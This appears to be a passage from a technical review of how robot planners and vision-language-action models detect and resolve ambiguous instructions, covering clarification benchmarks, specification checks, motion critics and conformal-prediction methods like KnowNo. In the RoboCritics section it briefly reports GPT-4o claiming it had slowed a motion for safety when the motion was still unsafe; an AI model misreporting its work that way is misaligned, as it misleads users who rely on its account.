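Naming the bin in the instruction reduced the number of programs with steps in the wrong order from 90 to 24. These programs typically opened the gripper before the arm reached the bin. Ying and colleagues explain that when the instruction gave no purpose, the models produced programs based only on the action. But "throw the rubbish" doesn't mention a bin, and a robot that drops the rubbish on the table has arguably followed the instruction. The test counted this as a failure because it accepted only one outcome, so some of the 90 programs may have followed a different interpretation rather than a bad plan.

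Success also rose with each level of detail on other tasks. The average went from 58% to 62% to 70% for taking out a light bulb, and from 14% to 18% to 27% for opening a wine bottle. Most of the remaining wine bottle failures came from the angle of the gripper.

These results support the idea that missing information leads to worse programs, but they don't isolate the effect of ambiguity, because the extra words also made the tasks easier to plan. People in a kitchen also wouldn't describe the robot's workspace in coordinates. About two-thirds of the outputs that the robot couldn't run came from two weak models, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen-turbo, and all eight models are now old. The study didn't measure whether models would ask for the missing detail if they could.

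Its categories also don't include a program that does the wrong task well. Ying and colleagues raised success by up to 35% by giving the model its failed code and a description of what had gone wrong, but this requires somebody to notice the failure. If the robot correctly loads the dishwasher for someone who wanted the plates dried, its cameras and joint sensors record a normal run.

### Whether coding models ask

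Tests of models on ordinary software tasks, without robots, provide more direct evidence about asking clarifying questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 descriptions of real problems in Python projects and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one with details left out. Six models then tried to fix the problems: Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder. In one condition, they could ask questions of another copy of GPT-4o, which played the user and had the full description.

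The models didn't ask questions unless explicitly prompted to, even when a lot of information was missing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore required them to ask questions in one experiment. All six models then fixed more problems than they had without asking, so they could often get useful information and use it. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, DeepSeek-v2 59%, and Llama 54%.

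Identifying when to ask was harder. The two Claude Sonnet models distinguished complete from incomplete descriptions with 84% and 89% accuracy, while the other four did much worse. Rewording the prompt helped only a little, and the improvement varied by model.

Some models also made poor use of the answers. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, was told, and then searched the project for them anyway. It fixed 52% of the problems for which it had obtained file locations and 55% of the others. The answers don't appear to have helped much, though the lower rate may only mean that it asked about harder problems.

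*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on smaller programming tasks. Two doctoral students deleted necessary information from complete task descriptions. This produced 419 ambiguous tasks, of which 199 were missing one piece of information, 169 were missing two and 51 were missing three. Unlike most coding tests, this one explicitly allowed the model to ask for clarification. At each turn, it had to either ask exactly one question or submit its final code.

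One of their measures rewards a model for asking about the gaps early. If hᵢ is 1 when the question at turn i covers a new gap and 0 otherwise, n is the number of turns and K is the number of gaps, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i / \log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1 / \log_2(i+1)}$$

Suppose a task has two gaps. A model that covers both in its first two questions scores 1. If its first question covers neither gap and its second covers one, it scores 0.63/1.63, or 0.39. But a model that covers one gap with its first question and then stops also scores 1, although it still has to guess about the other gap. Fang and colleagues therefore use a separate measure that penalizes stopping too early or asking too much.

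In tests, models that wrote good code weren't necessarily good at asking clarifying questions, and extra reasoning improved their code more than their ability to detect gaps in the instructions. They also got much worse at clarifying as the number of gaps increased. This is a concern for robots, since a request like "help me with the dishes" leaves far more than three things unspecified.

Some systems ask about ambiguous instructions instead of guessing. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) presents a framework in which a language model detects ambiguous requirements, asks about them and then writes code using the answers. The SG-CoT planner, described in the section on references, asks robot users directly. Other researchers train models to ask, which a later section covers. Guessing silently is therefore a common default in code written by language models, but designers can change it.

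The software results probably carry over to robots only in part. A coding agent can sometimes recover missing details by reading the project's files, and Claude Sonnet 4 often did this when it couldn't ask. A robot can find some clues in a kitchen too, but it can't learn from them whether the user wants the dishwasher to run tonight. A coding agent can also usually try a solution and undo it, so a wrong guess does less harm.

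### Why checking the code misses a wrong reading

Engineers normally check a program by comparing it with a *specification*, a precise statement of what it should do. NeSyRo, the system that Ahn, Choi and colleagues presented in October 2025, does this for robot code, but a language model writes the specification too. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the instruction and the robot's observations, and writes a specification with the main objectives and constraints. It then writes a program to satisfy it.
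2. A solver, which is software for checking logical statements, tests whether the program satisfies the specification. If it doesn't, the model receives an explanation and tries again.
3. For each skill in the program, NeSyRo multiplies two scores. One comes from a small language model and estimates how likely the skill is to succeed, given the instruction and the scene. The other is 1 if a planning program finds the skill possible and 0 if it doesn't.
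4. If the product is too low, the model writes a short program to collect missing information, for example by checking whether a drawer is locked. This program has to pass the same checks before the robot runs it.
5. Once every skill has a high enough score, the robot carries out the main program.

On a real robot arm with some relevant observations missing, NeSyRo succeeded in 57.5% of trials, compared with 10.6% for Code as Policies. It made seven irreversible mistakes, while Code as Policies made 53. This is strong evidence that checking a program and looking for missing facts can prevent many errors.

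But suppose the model interprets "help me with the dishes" as a request to load the dishwasher. Its specification might be "all dirty plates are in the dishwasher and the dishwasher is running". Line 1 of the example names the program `load_dishwasher`, and the remaining lines load the dishwasher. The solver finds that the program and the specification agree, and the planning program finds that every step is possible. NeSyRo may also open the dishwasher to check that it is empty. None of these checks compares the specification with what the woman wanted.

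The small language model's score provides some protection because it takes the instruction into account. It might be low for a step that makes little sense, such as putting a glass in the bin. But loading plates is a sensible way to help with the dishes, so the score would probably be high even if she wanted them dried.

If a model writes both the specification and the program from one reading of a request, comparing them can't reveal a misreading they share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model misreads 30% of requests and repeats each misreading in both texts. The comparison then detects none of them. If two independent readers wrote the texts instead, and each misread 30% of requests, both would be wrong only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so the comparison could miss no more than those cases. But in another 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of cases only one reader would be wrong, so the robot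 would often have to stop and find out which. Using two language models wouldn't provide full independence, because models with similar training are likely to make similar mistakes.

### Showing the assumptions

If the specification is based on a misreading of the request, someone who knows what the user meant has to catch the error. Wu's system, AssumptionMiner, lists a program's assumptions beside the code. It prompts a language model to find every decision that the request didn't require and to name a realistic alternative for each. It then links each assumption to the lines that depend on it. If the user changes an assumption, the system rewrites only those lines.

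For the dishwasher program, such a list might begin with "Help means loading the dishwasher; alternative: drying" and "The pan is not included; alternative: include it". The list contains what the model actually decided, whereas a question written in advance may concern something that turns out not to matter.

Wu tested how well language models could find the 676 assumptions in the collection. A combination of open-source models reached an F1 score of 0.82 under fairly loose scoring. When each description also had to name the same decision as the reference, the best score was 0.66. If precision and recall were both 0.66, a list with that score would miss about a third of the assumptions, and about a third of its entries would be wrong.

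A robot would also need different categories of assumption. Wu's six are input validation, data format, error policy, storage, performance and security, none of which obviously covers "the pan isn't one of the dishes". The rarest categories can also matter most. Only 3% of the tasks involved a security assumption, but a weak way of storing passwords can make a whole system unsafe. A robot's list of assumptions could likewise include several trivial details and omit the one that would lead it to ruin the pan.

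### Testing assumptions before moving

A robot can test some assumptions without involving the user. In *WSM-Aware HRI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4 Turbo list the assumptions behind an instruction and name the evidence needed to check them. The robot then checks them using its sensors, its record of past actions or data from connected devices, such as a smart light. Another call to the model removes any suspected problem that the evidence doesn't support. If a problem remains, the robot can explain it, ask a question, refuse or suggest an alternative.

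The system looks for a condition φ that the person assumes but the robot can't confirm:

$$\text{sat}_h(\phi) = 1 \;\text{ and }\; \text{sat}_r(\phi) = 0$$

sat_h is 1 if φ holds in the person's assumed picture of the world, and sat_r is 1 if φ holds according to the robot's evidence. In one demonstration, someone says "I'm thirsty. Pass me the water." The cup is opaque, so the robot has to check how heavy it is. If it is too light, the robot says there isn't enough water and asks whether to add some or bring a different drink.

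Zhang and colleagues tried ten situations five times each, with small changes between trials. Three annotators labelled the trials without seeing the system's output. The table shows how often several versions of the system matched their labels for the type of problem and for whether to intervene before acting.

| Version | Type of problem | Intervention before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88% | 86% |
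| No data from connected devices | 74% | 72% |
| Assumptions listed but not revised against evidence | 64% | 60% |
| Language model alone | 46% | 42% |
| Recovery after something goes wrong | 28% | 10% |

Testing the assumptions clearly helped in these trials, but there were only ten situations, and the researchers designed them to contain problems the system could classify. The system did worst when people disagreed. It gave the expected response in three of five trials when a parent wanted the television off and a child wanted it on, and in three of five when a doctor and patient disagreed about continuing treatment.

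In the kitchen, the system could check that the plates are dirty, the dishwasher is empty and there is detergent. These facts would all be true even if she wanted the plates dried. No sensor directly measures whether she wants the robot to load the dishwasher. Her actions provide evidence, as in the example where she held out a wet plate, but the robot would still be estimating her goal.

### Checking how the robot moves

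The third remedy tests the motion that a program produces. The system by Kim and colleagues runs the program in simulation and applies five checks, called *critics*, for collisions, excessive speed, use of too much space, fast movement in the direction of the gripper's fingers, and places where the arm could pinch someone's hand. The speed check divides the distance each part of the arm moves by the time it takes. If a part moves 6 centimetres in 0.05 seconds, its speed is 1.2 metres per second, which exceeds the 1 metre per second recommended in the system's sample warning. The user can then press a button to have GPT-4o revise the program.

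Programs written with the rules in the prompt averaged 6.3 out of 10 for safety and efficiency over three tasks, compared with 7.7 for programs revised after the checks. This comparison favours the checks, because they also produced the scores. GPT-4o sometimes wrote that it had reduced the speed for safety when the motion was still unsafe. A model's description of its program can therefore be wrong, which is another reason not to rely entirely on a model's list of assumptions.

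In a study with 18 people, those who had the checks wrote better programs for recycling objects (6.8 against 5.6) and for sorting them (6.7 against 5.4). For preparing breakfast, the difference was too uncertain to count as an improvement. Some participants found the automatic fixes too cautious. One described a robot that got stuck avoiding an object when it could have moved above it.

The checks are the same whatever the user wanted, so they can detect that the arm is moving too fast but not that it is doing the wrong task. Kim and colleagues suggest adding checks on goals and the order of steps in future work. Until then, the user has to watch the simulation and decide whether it matches what she wanted.

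The table compares how the four systems would probably handle particular mistakes in the kitchen. These are inferences from how the systems work, not test results.

| Mistake | NeSyRo | AssumptionMiner | WSM-Aware HRI | RoboCritics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted the plates dried | Misses it | Shows it if the list includes it | Misses it | Misses it |
| She counts the pan as a dish | Misses it | Shows it if the list includes it | Misses it | Misses it |
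| The dishwasher is full of clean plates | Finds it | May show the assumption | Finds it | Misses it |
| The arm moves too fast beside her | Misses it | May show the speed | Misses it | Finds it |

A robot could combine these methods. It would list its assumptions, use its sensors and motion checks to settle the ones about the kitchen and the arm, and show her only the rest. In the example, it might tell her that it plans to load the dishwasher and leave the pan. A short list matters because people don't always read what a system shows them. One participant in the study by Kim and colleagues admitted to pressing the buttons without analysing the changes, thinking that if the first fix failed, another click might work.

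## Robots that go straight from images and words to motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) doesn't write a program, so there is nothing from which to extract a list of assumptions. Line 5 of the dishwasher program showed that the plates would go in the lower rack. In a VLA, that choice depends on billions of learned weights, and a bystander can see it only when the arm moves towards the lower rack. The bystander also has to infer the task and the objects from the motion.

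Splitting the model in two doesn't necessarily help. Figure's *Helix* describes a humanoid with two networks. The slower one handles high-level goals and outputs a *latent representation*, a list of numbers that a person can't read. The faster one turns those numbers into movements 200 times a second. π0.5 writes readable subtasks, such as "pick up the plate", but even these don't show whether the robot is going to dry the plate or load it.

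### When the image gives away the task

People usually record demonstrations for VLAs one task at a time. An operator sets up a cabinet and opens it many times, then moves on to picking up a bottle. In the data, the cabinet always appears with the instruction "open the cabinet". The image is enough to predict the movement, so the network can copy the demonstrations well without using the words. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *vision shortcut*.

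They explain it with Bayes' rule. With v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the movement, the model's choice of movement is

$$\pi(a \mid v, \ell) = p(a \mid v)\;\frac{p(\ell \mid a, v)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

The factor p(a | v) is the probability of the movement given only the image. The fraction adjusts it for the words. If the image already determines the instruction, the top and bottom of the fraction are both close to 1, so the fraction is too, and the words have almost no effect.

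Mixing a few other tasks into the data doesn't help much. The words can add at most H(ℓ | v) of information about the movement, which is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains given the image. This is 0 bits if a scene always goes with one task, 1 bit if two tasks are equally common, and only 0.29 bits if one of the two makes up 95% of the demonstrations.

To test how well a robot could do tasks using only images, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA without words and compared it with one trained normally. They used RoboCasa and LIBERO, two collections of simulated tasks.

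| Test | Images only | Images and words |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tabletop tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

Of the four LIBERO sets, only LIBERO Goal uses the same scene for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer and putting it on the stove. It has ten tasks, so 9.8% is about what a robot would score by picking one at random.

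The high scores in the "images only" column show that a model could do well on those tests without using the words, but they don't show that a normally trained model ignores them. The 97.4% result shows that the normally trained model uses the words when it has no other way to tell the tasks apart.

Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, has the network process each example both with and without the instruction. Training rewards the network when its representation of the movement makes the instruction easier to predict than the image alone does. On SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the training data, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%.

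A robot that pays more attention to words still has a problem when the words fit several tasks. Suppose the woman in the kitchen is equally likely to say "help me with the dishes" whether she wants them loaded, washed or dried. The fraction in the formula is then 1 for every movement, so the image determines the action again. If 70% of the demonstrations in similar kitchens showed loading (an invented figure), a model that had learned the formula perfectly would start loading 70% of the time. It would load them as smoothly as if she had asked for that, because the demonstrators knew their task and had no reason to hesitate.

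### Removing the words, then changing them

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested normally trained VLAs, removing the instruction only when the robot was about to act. The table gives success rates with and without the instruction. The scene usually makes the task clear in the object tasks, but not in the goal tasks.

| Model | Object tasks, with | Object tasks, without | Goal tasks, with | Goal tasks, without |
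|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% | 0% | not reported | not reported |

Every model with results for both the goal and object tasks lost more success on the goal tasks, as expected if models rely on the vision shortcut. But the loss on the object tasks ranged from 4 percentage points to 89, which left that model with no successes. The model's design doesn't fully explain this range. A version of SmolVLA trained on a different set of tasks, MetaWorld, succeeded on 82% of the easy tasks in that set without an instruction and 85% with one.

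A model can depend on having an instruction without following its meaning. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% when they asked for it normally. Information about the wording reaches the later layers of these networks. A simple classifier could identify the type of prompt, such as normal, negated or missing, from the activity there more than 99% of the time. Identifying the type of prompt is much easier than working out what the prompt means, but the result suggests that π0.5 encoded the negation and did the task anyway.

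Grant and colleagues also copied π0.5's internal activity from one task into another while the robot was working. The arm then followed the path of the copied task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. On a real arm, they recorded the activity, moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, and then copied the activity back in. The gripper went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without the copying, it reached for the object in its new place, so the model can adjust to what the camera shows. The result still suggests that a VLA learns, in part, a set of movements tied to particular places, and that the image and the words select one of them.

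Such internal activity might eventually replace readable code as a way to see which task a robot is about to perform. A classifier could identify the current task from the vision-language part of π0.5 with 76.4% accuracy. A tool built on this could display the task before the arm moved, but it would be wrong about one time in four and could only identify tasks in its training data.

If words mainly select stored movements, a new instruction should often fail even in a familiar scene. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) tested this with π0.5 by leaving every object in place in the LIBERO scenes and changing only the task. The model attempted each task 20 times.

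| Change to the instruction | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 93.8% |
| A different object ("pick up the ramekin", not the bowl) | 38 | 29.3% |
| A different destination ("on the stove", not the plate) | 13 | 0% |
| A different description of position | 5 | 11.0% |
| A drawer action instead of moving an object | 3 | 31.7% |

Across the 59 changed tasks, the average was 21.4%. Hou and Zhao conclude that the model largely ignores language. The zero for new destinations may also reflect gaps in what the model had learned to do, because they checked that each new task was physically possible but not that π0.5 had the skill to do it. A model that understood "stove" but had never learned to carry a bowl there from that position would also fail.

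These results seem to conflict with π0.5's success rate of over 90% on the original goal tasks, where it has to use the words. Both results make sense if instructions work mostly as labels for movements the model has learned. It was trained on ten instructions for one scene and can tell them apart, but the new instructions combine familiar words in ways that don't match any of its labels. In the kitchen, a VLA trained on both "load the plates" and "dry the plates" might reliably distinguish them and still put the plates in the dishwasher when someone says "put the plates on the table".

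Hou and Zhao found that more varied training helped only partly. Demonstrations of one new task raised success on it from 3.75% to 90%, though a network can memorise a single task. When they trained on five new tasks and one original task, success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%, but it fell to 4% when they added the other 39 original tasks. Hou and Zhao see a fundamental limitation of current VLAs, but their evidence is too limited to support that conclusion, because they adjusted only a small set of added weights, using one graphics card, and tried each new task only five or ten times.

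### Making a VLA stop when several objects fit

None of these models can report that an instruction is ambiguous. Darabi and Trivedi (2026), in *ProGAL-VLA*, added a check between the words and the arm:

1. A vision-language model reduces the instruction to a short goal, such as "grasp green mug".
2. An object detector lists the objects in the scene and their positions in three dimensions.
3. The system compares the goal with each object and gives object i a weight αᵢ. The weights add up to 1.
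4. It computes the entropy of the weights, H = −Σ αᵢ ln αᵢ, which is high when several objects match about equally well.
5. If the entropy is too high, the system outputs a "clarify" signal. Otherwise, the movement network receives the matched object, without the original words, and starts to act.

In a made-up example, weights of 0.98 for one glass and 0.02 for another give an entropy of 0.10. If the weights are 0.5 each, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the robot should stop.

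Darabi and Trivedi tested this on 2,400 simulated instructions, half of them ambiguous. They created the ambiguity by removing words for colour and size until at least two objects matched, as with "pick up the block" in a scene with red and blue blocks. ProGAL-VLA asked for clarification on 81% of the ambiguous instructions and carried out 89% of the clear ones. OpenVLA, the older model it builds on, scored 9% and 74%. The gap on ambiguous instructions is weak evidence of how well OpenVLA recognises ambiguity, because OpenVLA had no mechanism for asking for clarification. Without the training that ties short goals to particular objects, ProGAL-VLA asked on only 42% of the ambiguous instructions, which is a more informative comparison.

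The check covers only which object the person means. If there is one glass and the robot doesn't know whether to wash it or dry it, all the weight falls on that glass, so the entropy is low and the check misses the ambiguity. Plurals are likely to cause the opposite mistake. "Put away the plates" could spread the weight evenly over three plates, for an entropy of 1.10, and the robot would stop to ask which plate when the person meant all of them. Darabi and Trivedi didn't test either case, and they didn't use a real robot. Their method also doesn't produce a question for the person to answer, whereas Ask-to-Act trains a VLA to ask one.

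### Instructions that nothing can satisfy

Unlike an ambiguous instruction, one with a *false premise* assumes something untrue, so nothing the robot could do would fit it. "Take the blue bowl" has a false premise when there is no bowl. Asking "which bowl?" would then make no sense, so the robot should say that it can't find one.

*ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight VLAs on instructions with false premises. (This is not the Hou who worked on LangGap.) It turned LIBERO tasks into 1,413 impossible ones, whose instructions contradict themselves, name an object that isn't there, misstate an object's position, or ask for something physically impossible. Each model also attempted the matching original task from the same starting position. The table shows how often five of the models completed the original task under each kind of instruction.

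| Model | Valid instruction | Impossible instruction |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.5% | 77.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.3% | 71.1% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 92.1% | 63.2% |
| π0-FAST | 83.4% | 44.8% |
| OpenVLA | 78.7% | 22.5% |

π0.5 usually did the familiar task anyway. When the instruction contradicted itself, its success rate on the original task hardly changed, at 93.8% compared with 95.0%.

A robot can fail by fumbling as well as by refusing, so OpenVLA's 22.5% doesn't necessarily mean it is more cautious. Hou and colleagues therefore examined the attempts in which a model failed under the impossible instruction but had succeeded under the valid one. On average, the eight models still covered 59% to 74% of the usual approach to the original object, and their movements were only 13% to 37% smaller. Hou and colleagues call this *Failed Persistence*. Some attempts did depart from the original task, but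 many others failed because of clumsiness rather than refusal.

The researchers also tried adding a prompt that told the models to check the premises and hold back if there was a conflict. With π0-FAST, completion of the original task under impossible instructions fell by 20.8 percentage points, but success under valid instructions fell by 38.8 points. The prompt disrupted the model's performance generally instead of making it selective. This is unsurprising in models that learned from demonstrations of tasks someone wanted done. Hou and colleagues cite an earlier project that trained a VLA to detect false premises and reply with a correction, so these models may fail to object partly because they weren't trained to.

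### Thirty homes, three assigned tasks

Figure's Helix 2.5 completed 56% of whole tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026). The company wrote the scoring rules in advance, gave no credit for partial results and counted any safety intervention as a failure. In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 toys in a basket, taking no more than a minute per toy. When it folded a towel, the four corners had to be within an inch of each other. When it made the bed, the pillows and both top corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the bed.

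The toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot. A network with the same task training, but without the earlier training on recordings of human behaviour, succeeded in only 9% of trials. This is good evidence, though from the company itself, that training on such recordings helps a robot do a known job in an unknown house. Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

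The rules also settled the task (g), the objects (S) and most of how to act (θ) before the robot entered. Figure used a separate version of the network for each task, so loading a network meant choosing the task. Every toy had to go in the basket, whereas a parent might want a half-built train track left on the floor. The towels had one correct fold, though some households fold them in thirds.

Researchers could use the same homes to test how well a robot interprets ambiguous instructions. A single network would have to be able to do all three tasks. The resident would ask, "can you sort out the bedroom?" when there were toys on the carpet, towels on a chair and an unmade bed. She would write down what she meant before the robot started, and scorers would compare the room with her note afterward.

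## How a robot can tell that an instruction is ambiguous

A robot in that test wouldn't see the resident's note, so it would have to work out whether her request has more than one plausible reading. Researchers have tried four main signals of ambiguity. The table gives invented results for each signal when the request is "help me with the dishes".

| Signal | What the system does | Result that suggests ambiguity |
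|---|---|---|
| The model's own statement | Asks the model how sure it is | "40% confident" |
| Disagreement among samples | Has the model plan 15 times | Seven plans wash, five dry, three load |
| Probabilities of options | Has the model choose from a list and reads off the probabilities | Wash 0.45, put away 0.30 |
| Debate | Has several models discuss the request | They agree on a question to ask |

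Asking the model directly how confident it is, or whether an instruction is ambiguous, takes only one more prompt. In a sample prompt from *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), the model chooses an action in an office kitchen and then gives its confidence as a percentage. But the answers aren't always informative. When Ding and colleagues asked models to label instructions as "clear" or "ambiguous", most were heavily biased towards one label or the other.

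*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared models' stated beliefs with their actions when a helper told them which piece to place. The models asked more questions when their stated beliefs were spread over more pieces, but the link was too weak for that spread to be a reliable trigger for asking.

A robot can also look for ambiguity without measuring confidence. In *CIRRA* (2026), a language model checks whether each action in a request matches exactly one of the robot's skills and whether its location is complete. If either check fails, the robot asks for clarification and offers a short list of interpretations. The first check would catch "help", which fits several skills, but neither checks whether it is clear which of two glasses the person means.

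### KnowNo: turning probabilities into a decision to ask

Much of the later research builds on KnowNo, a method that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, based on *conformal prediction*. This statistical technique turns a model's scores into a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. KnowNo works in five steps:

1. **Generate options.** A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here".
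2. **Score them.** The model chooses one letter, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score, f. Comparing letters avoids a bias against long options. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so longer sentences tend to score lower.
3. **Calibrate.** The researchers collect N cases for which they know the right option and compute 1 − f(correct option) for each. They sort these numbers and take the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉-th smallest as q, where ε is the error rate they will accept and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
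4. **Drop unlikely options.** In a new case, the robot keeps every option with f of at least 1 − q.
5. **Act or ask.** If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and ε is 0.2. Then (19 + 1) × 0.8 = 16, so q is the 16th smallest number. If that number is 0.75, the cut-off is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. For "help me with the dishes", the model might give these scores (all the numbers are invented, and the list is shorter than KnowNo's):

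| Option | Score f | At least 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| Wash | 0.45 | Keep |
| Put away | 0.30 | Keep |
| Dry | 0.15 | Drop |
| An option not listed here | 0.10 | Drop |

Two options remain, so the robot asks whether she wants the dishes washed or put away.

The 80% comes from how the cases rank. If the new case comes from the same source as the 19 calibration cases, its value of 1 − f(correct option) is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 16 in 20 chance of being among the 16 smallest, and so no larger than q. When it is, the correct option scores at least 1 − q and stays on the list. If the woman wanted the glasses dried, this case is among the up to 20% in which the method may fail.

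The argument doesn't require accurate probabilities. If a model often gives wrong options high probabilities, the right option will score low in many calibration cases. This lowers the cut-off, so more options stay and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E over A and B regardless of content. The robot still met the target success rate, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when it used Google's PaLM 2.

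Over many possible sets of 19 calibration cases, the true success rate averages 80% but typically varies by about nine percentage points from one set to another. With 400 cases, the number Ren and colleagues used, it varies by about two points. They also made ε slightly stricter so that 99% of calibration sets would meet the target.

A task with several steps needs a different calibration because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole sequence as one case and give it the lowest score among its correct steps. They apply the resulting cut-off at every step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that the ranking argument assumes new cases are interchangeable with calibration cases, an assumption that is less plausible for sequences of decisions.

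### What KnowNo achieved

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo on a simulated table with blocks and bowls. The requests were vague about an object ("receptacle" for a bowl), a number ("a few blocks") or a position ("next to the green bowl"). Overall, KnowNo's success rate stayed closer to the 85% target than those of the other methods. One of these, Simple Set, selects the most probable options until their scores add up to the target. It uses the model's probabilities as they are, and at some success levels it needed up to 24% more help than KnowNo.

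Ren and colleagues then used two real robots. One sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked sweets, though the prompt mentioned only some of these preferences. The other moved objects around an office kitchen. The researchers adjusted Simple Set to make equally good plans so that they could compare the number of questions fairly.

| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Average options left | Trials with a question |
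|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food: KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 92% |
| Sorting food: Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 100% |
| Sorting food: never asks | 41% | 38% | – | 0% |
| Office kitchen: KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Office kitchen: Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| Office kitchen: never asks | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |

Asking questions raised the share of correct plans from 41% to 76% in one test and from 62% to 87% in the other. But KnowNo asked at least one question in nearly every sorting trial, which would soon annoy someone at home. In the office kitchen, the 11-point gap between correct plans and completed tasks came from failures in carrying out the plans, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

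### What the guarantee requires

The calibration cases have to resemble the ones the robot will meet later. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen loses its guarantee in a home, where people ask for different things in different words. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect cases from its own user, who would tell it what she meant. Labelling 400 cases took the researchers about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

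The right option also has to be available. Option E covers possibilities that the model left out, because it lets the person name what she wants. This helps only if E passes the cut-off, which it didn't in the example. If she wanted the pan left to soak, none of the options she heard would be right. KnowNo assumes that she would stop the robot in that case, and that she chooses the right option whenever it is offered. The guarantee would not hold for someone who says "yes, fine" without listening.

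The guarantee also depends on the text describing the scene correctly. If the detector misses the cast-iron pan, neither the options nor the question will include it.

Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average over all instructions. Suppose 80% of the requests in a home are clear, and the robot gets 95% of those right but only 45% of the ambiguous ones. Its overall success rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.85, which meets an 85% target even though the robot gets more than half of the ambiguous requests wrong.

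Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the number of questions the robot asks. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reports that vision-language models give overconfident probabilities in ambiguous situations, and that conformal prediction compensates by producing long lists of options, which lead to too many questions. Its system splits the model's reasoning into three separate queries before calibrating, which makes the probabilities more accurate and reduces the need for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) includes conformal prediction in the planner's training, so the planner learns to leave fewer options open. Both methods keep the ranking argument and improve the scores it uses.

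### CLARA: disagreement among samples

Some companies don't give access to their models' probabilities. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) works around this by having a model plan the same task 15 times, each time changing the sample requests in the prompt and shuffling the list of objects. If the command is clear, these changes shouldn't affect the plan much.

CLARA measures disagreement with *word vectors*, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. If y₁ to yₙ are the objects chosen in n plans and g(y) is the vector for y, the uncertainty is the average distance between pairs:

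$$\sigma = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lVert g(y_i) - g(y_j) \rVert$$

In Park and colleagues' example, three plans for "pick a block" are to pick a yellow, a red and a blue block. The pairwise distances are 2.5, 1.7 and 2.3, so σ is about 2.2. If all three plans were to pick the red block, σ would be 0.

These distances reflect how people use words, not what happens if the robot chooses wrongly. "Metal bowl" and "plastic bowl" probably have similar vectors, even though the robot should put only the plastic one in a microwave.

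CLARA treats a command as unclear if σ is above a threshold. It then asks the model whether this robot could do the task. If it could, the command counts as ambiguous and the robot asks a question. If not, the command counts as *infeasible*, and no answer from the user would help. The same command can fall into different categories for different robots. Park and colleagues give the example of "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a kitchen with a coffee machine. This is clear for a cooking robot, which should make coffee, infeasible for a cleaning robot and ambiguous for a massage robot.

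GPT-3.5 generated most of the 5,222 commands in the main test of CLARA, and four people checked them. Using InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, CLARA put 71.0% of the commands in the right category. When asked directly for the category, InstructGPT was right 53.2% of the time.

CLARA first finds unclear commands and then checks whether the robot could carry them out, and this split probably explains its large lead better than the sampling does. Sampling separated unclear commands from clear ones about as well as a measure computed from the model's probabilities. The chance that a randomly chosen unclear command got a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen clear one was 0.870 for CLARA and 0.867 for the other measure. Sampling is still useful when the probabilities aren't available, though generating 15 plans takes more time and computing than generating one.

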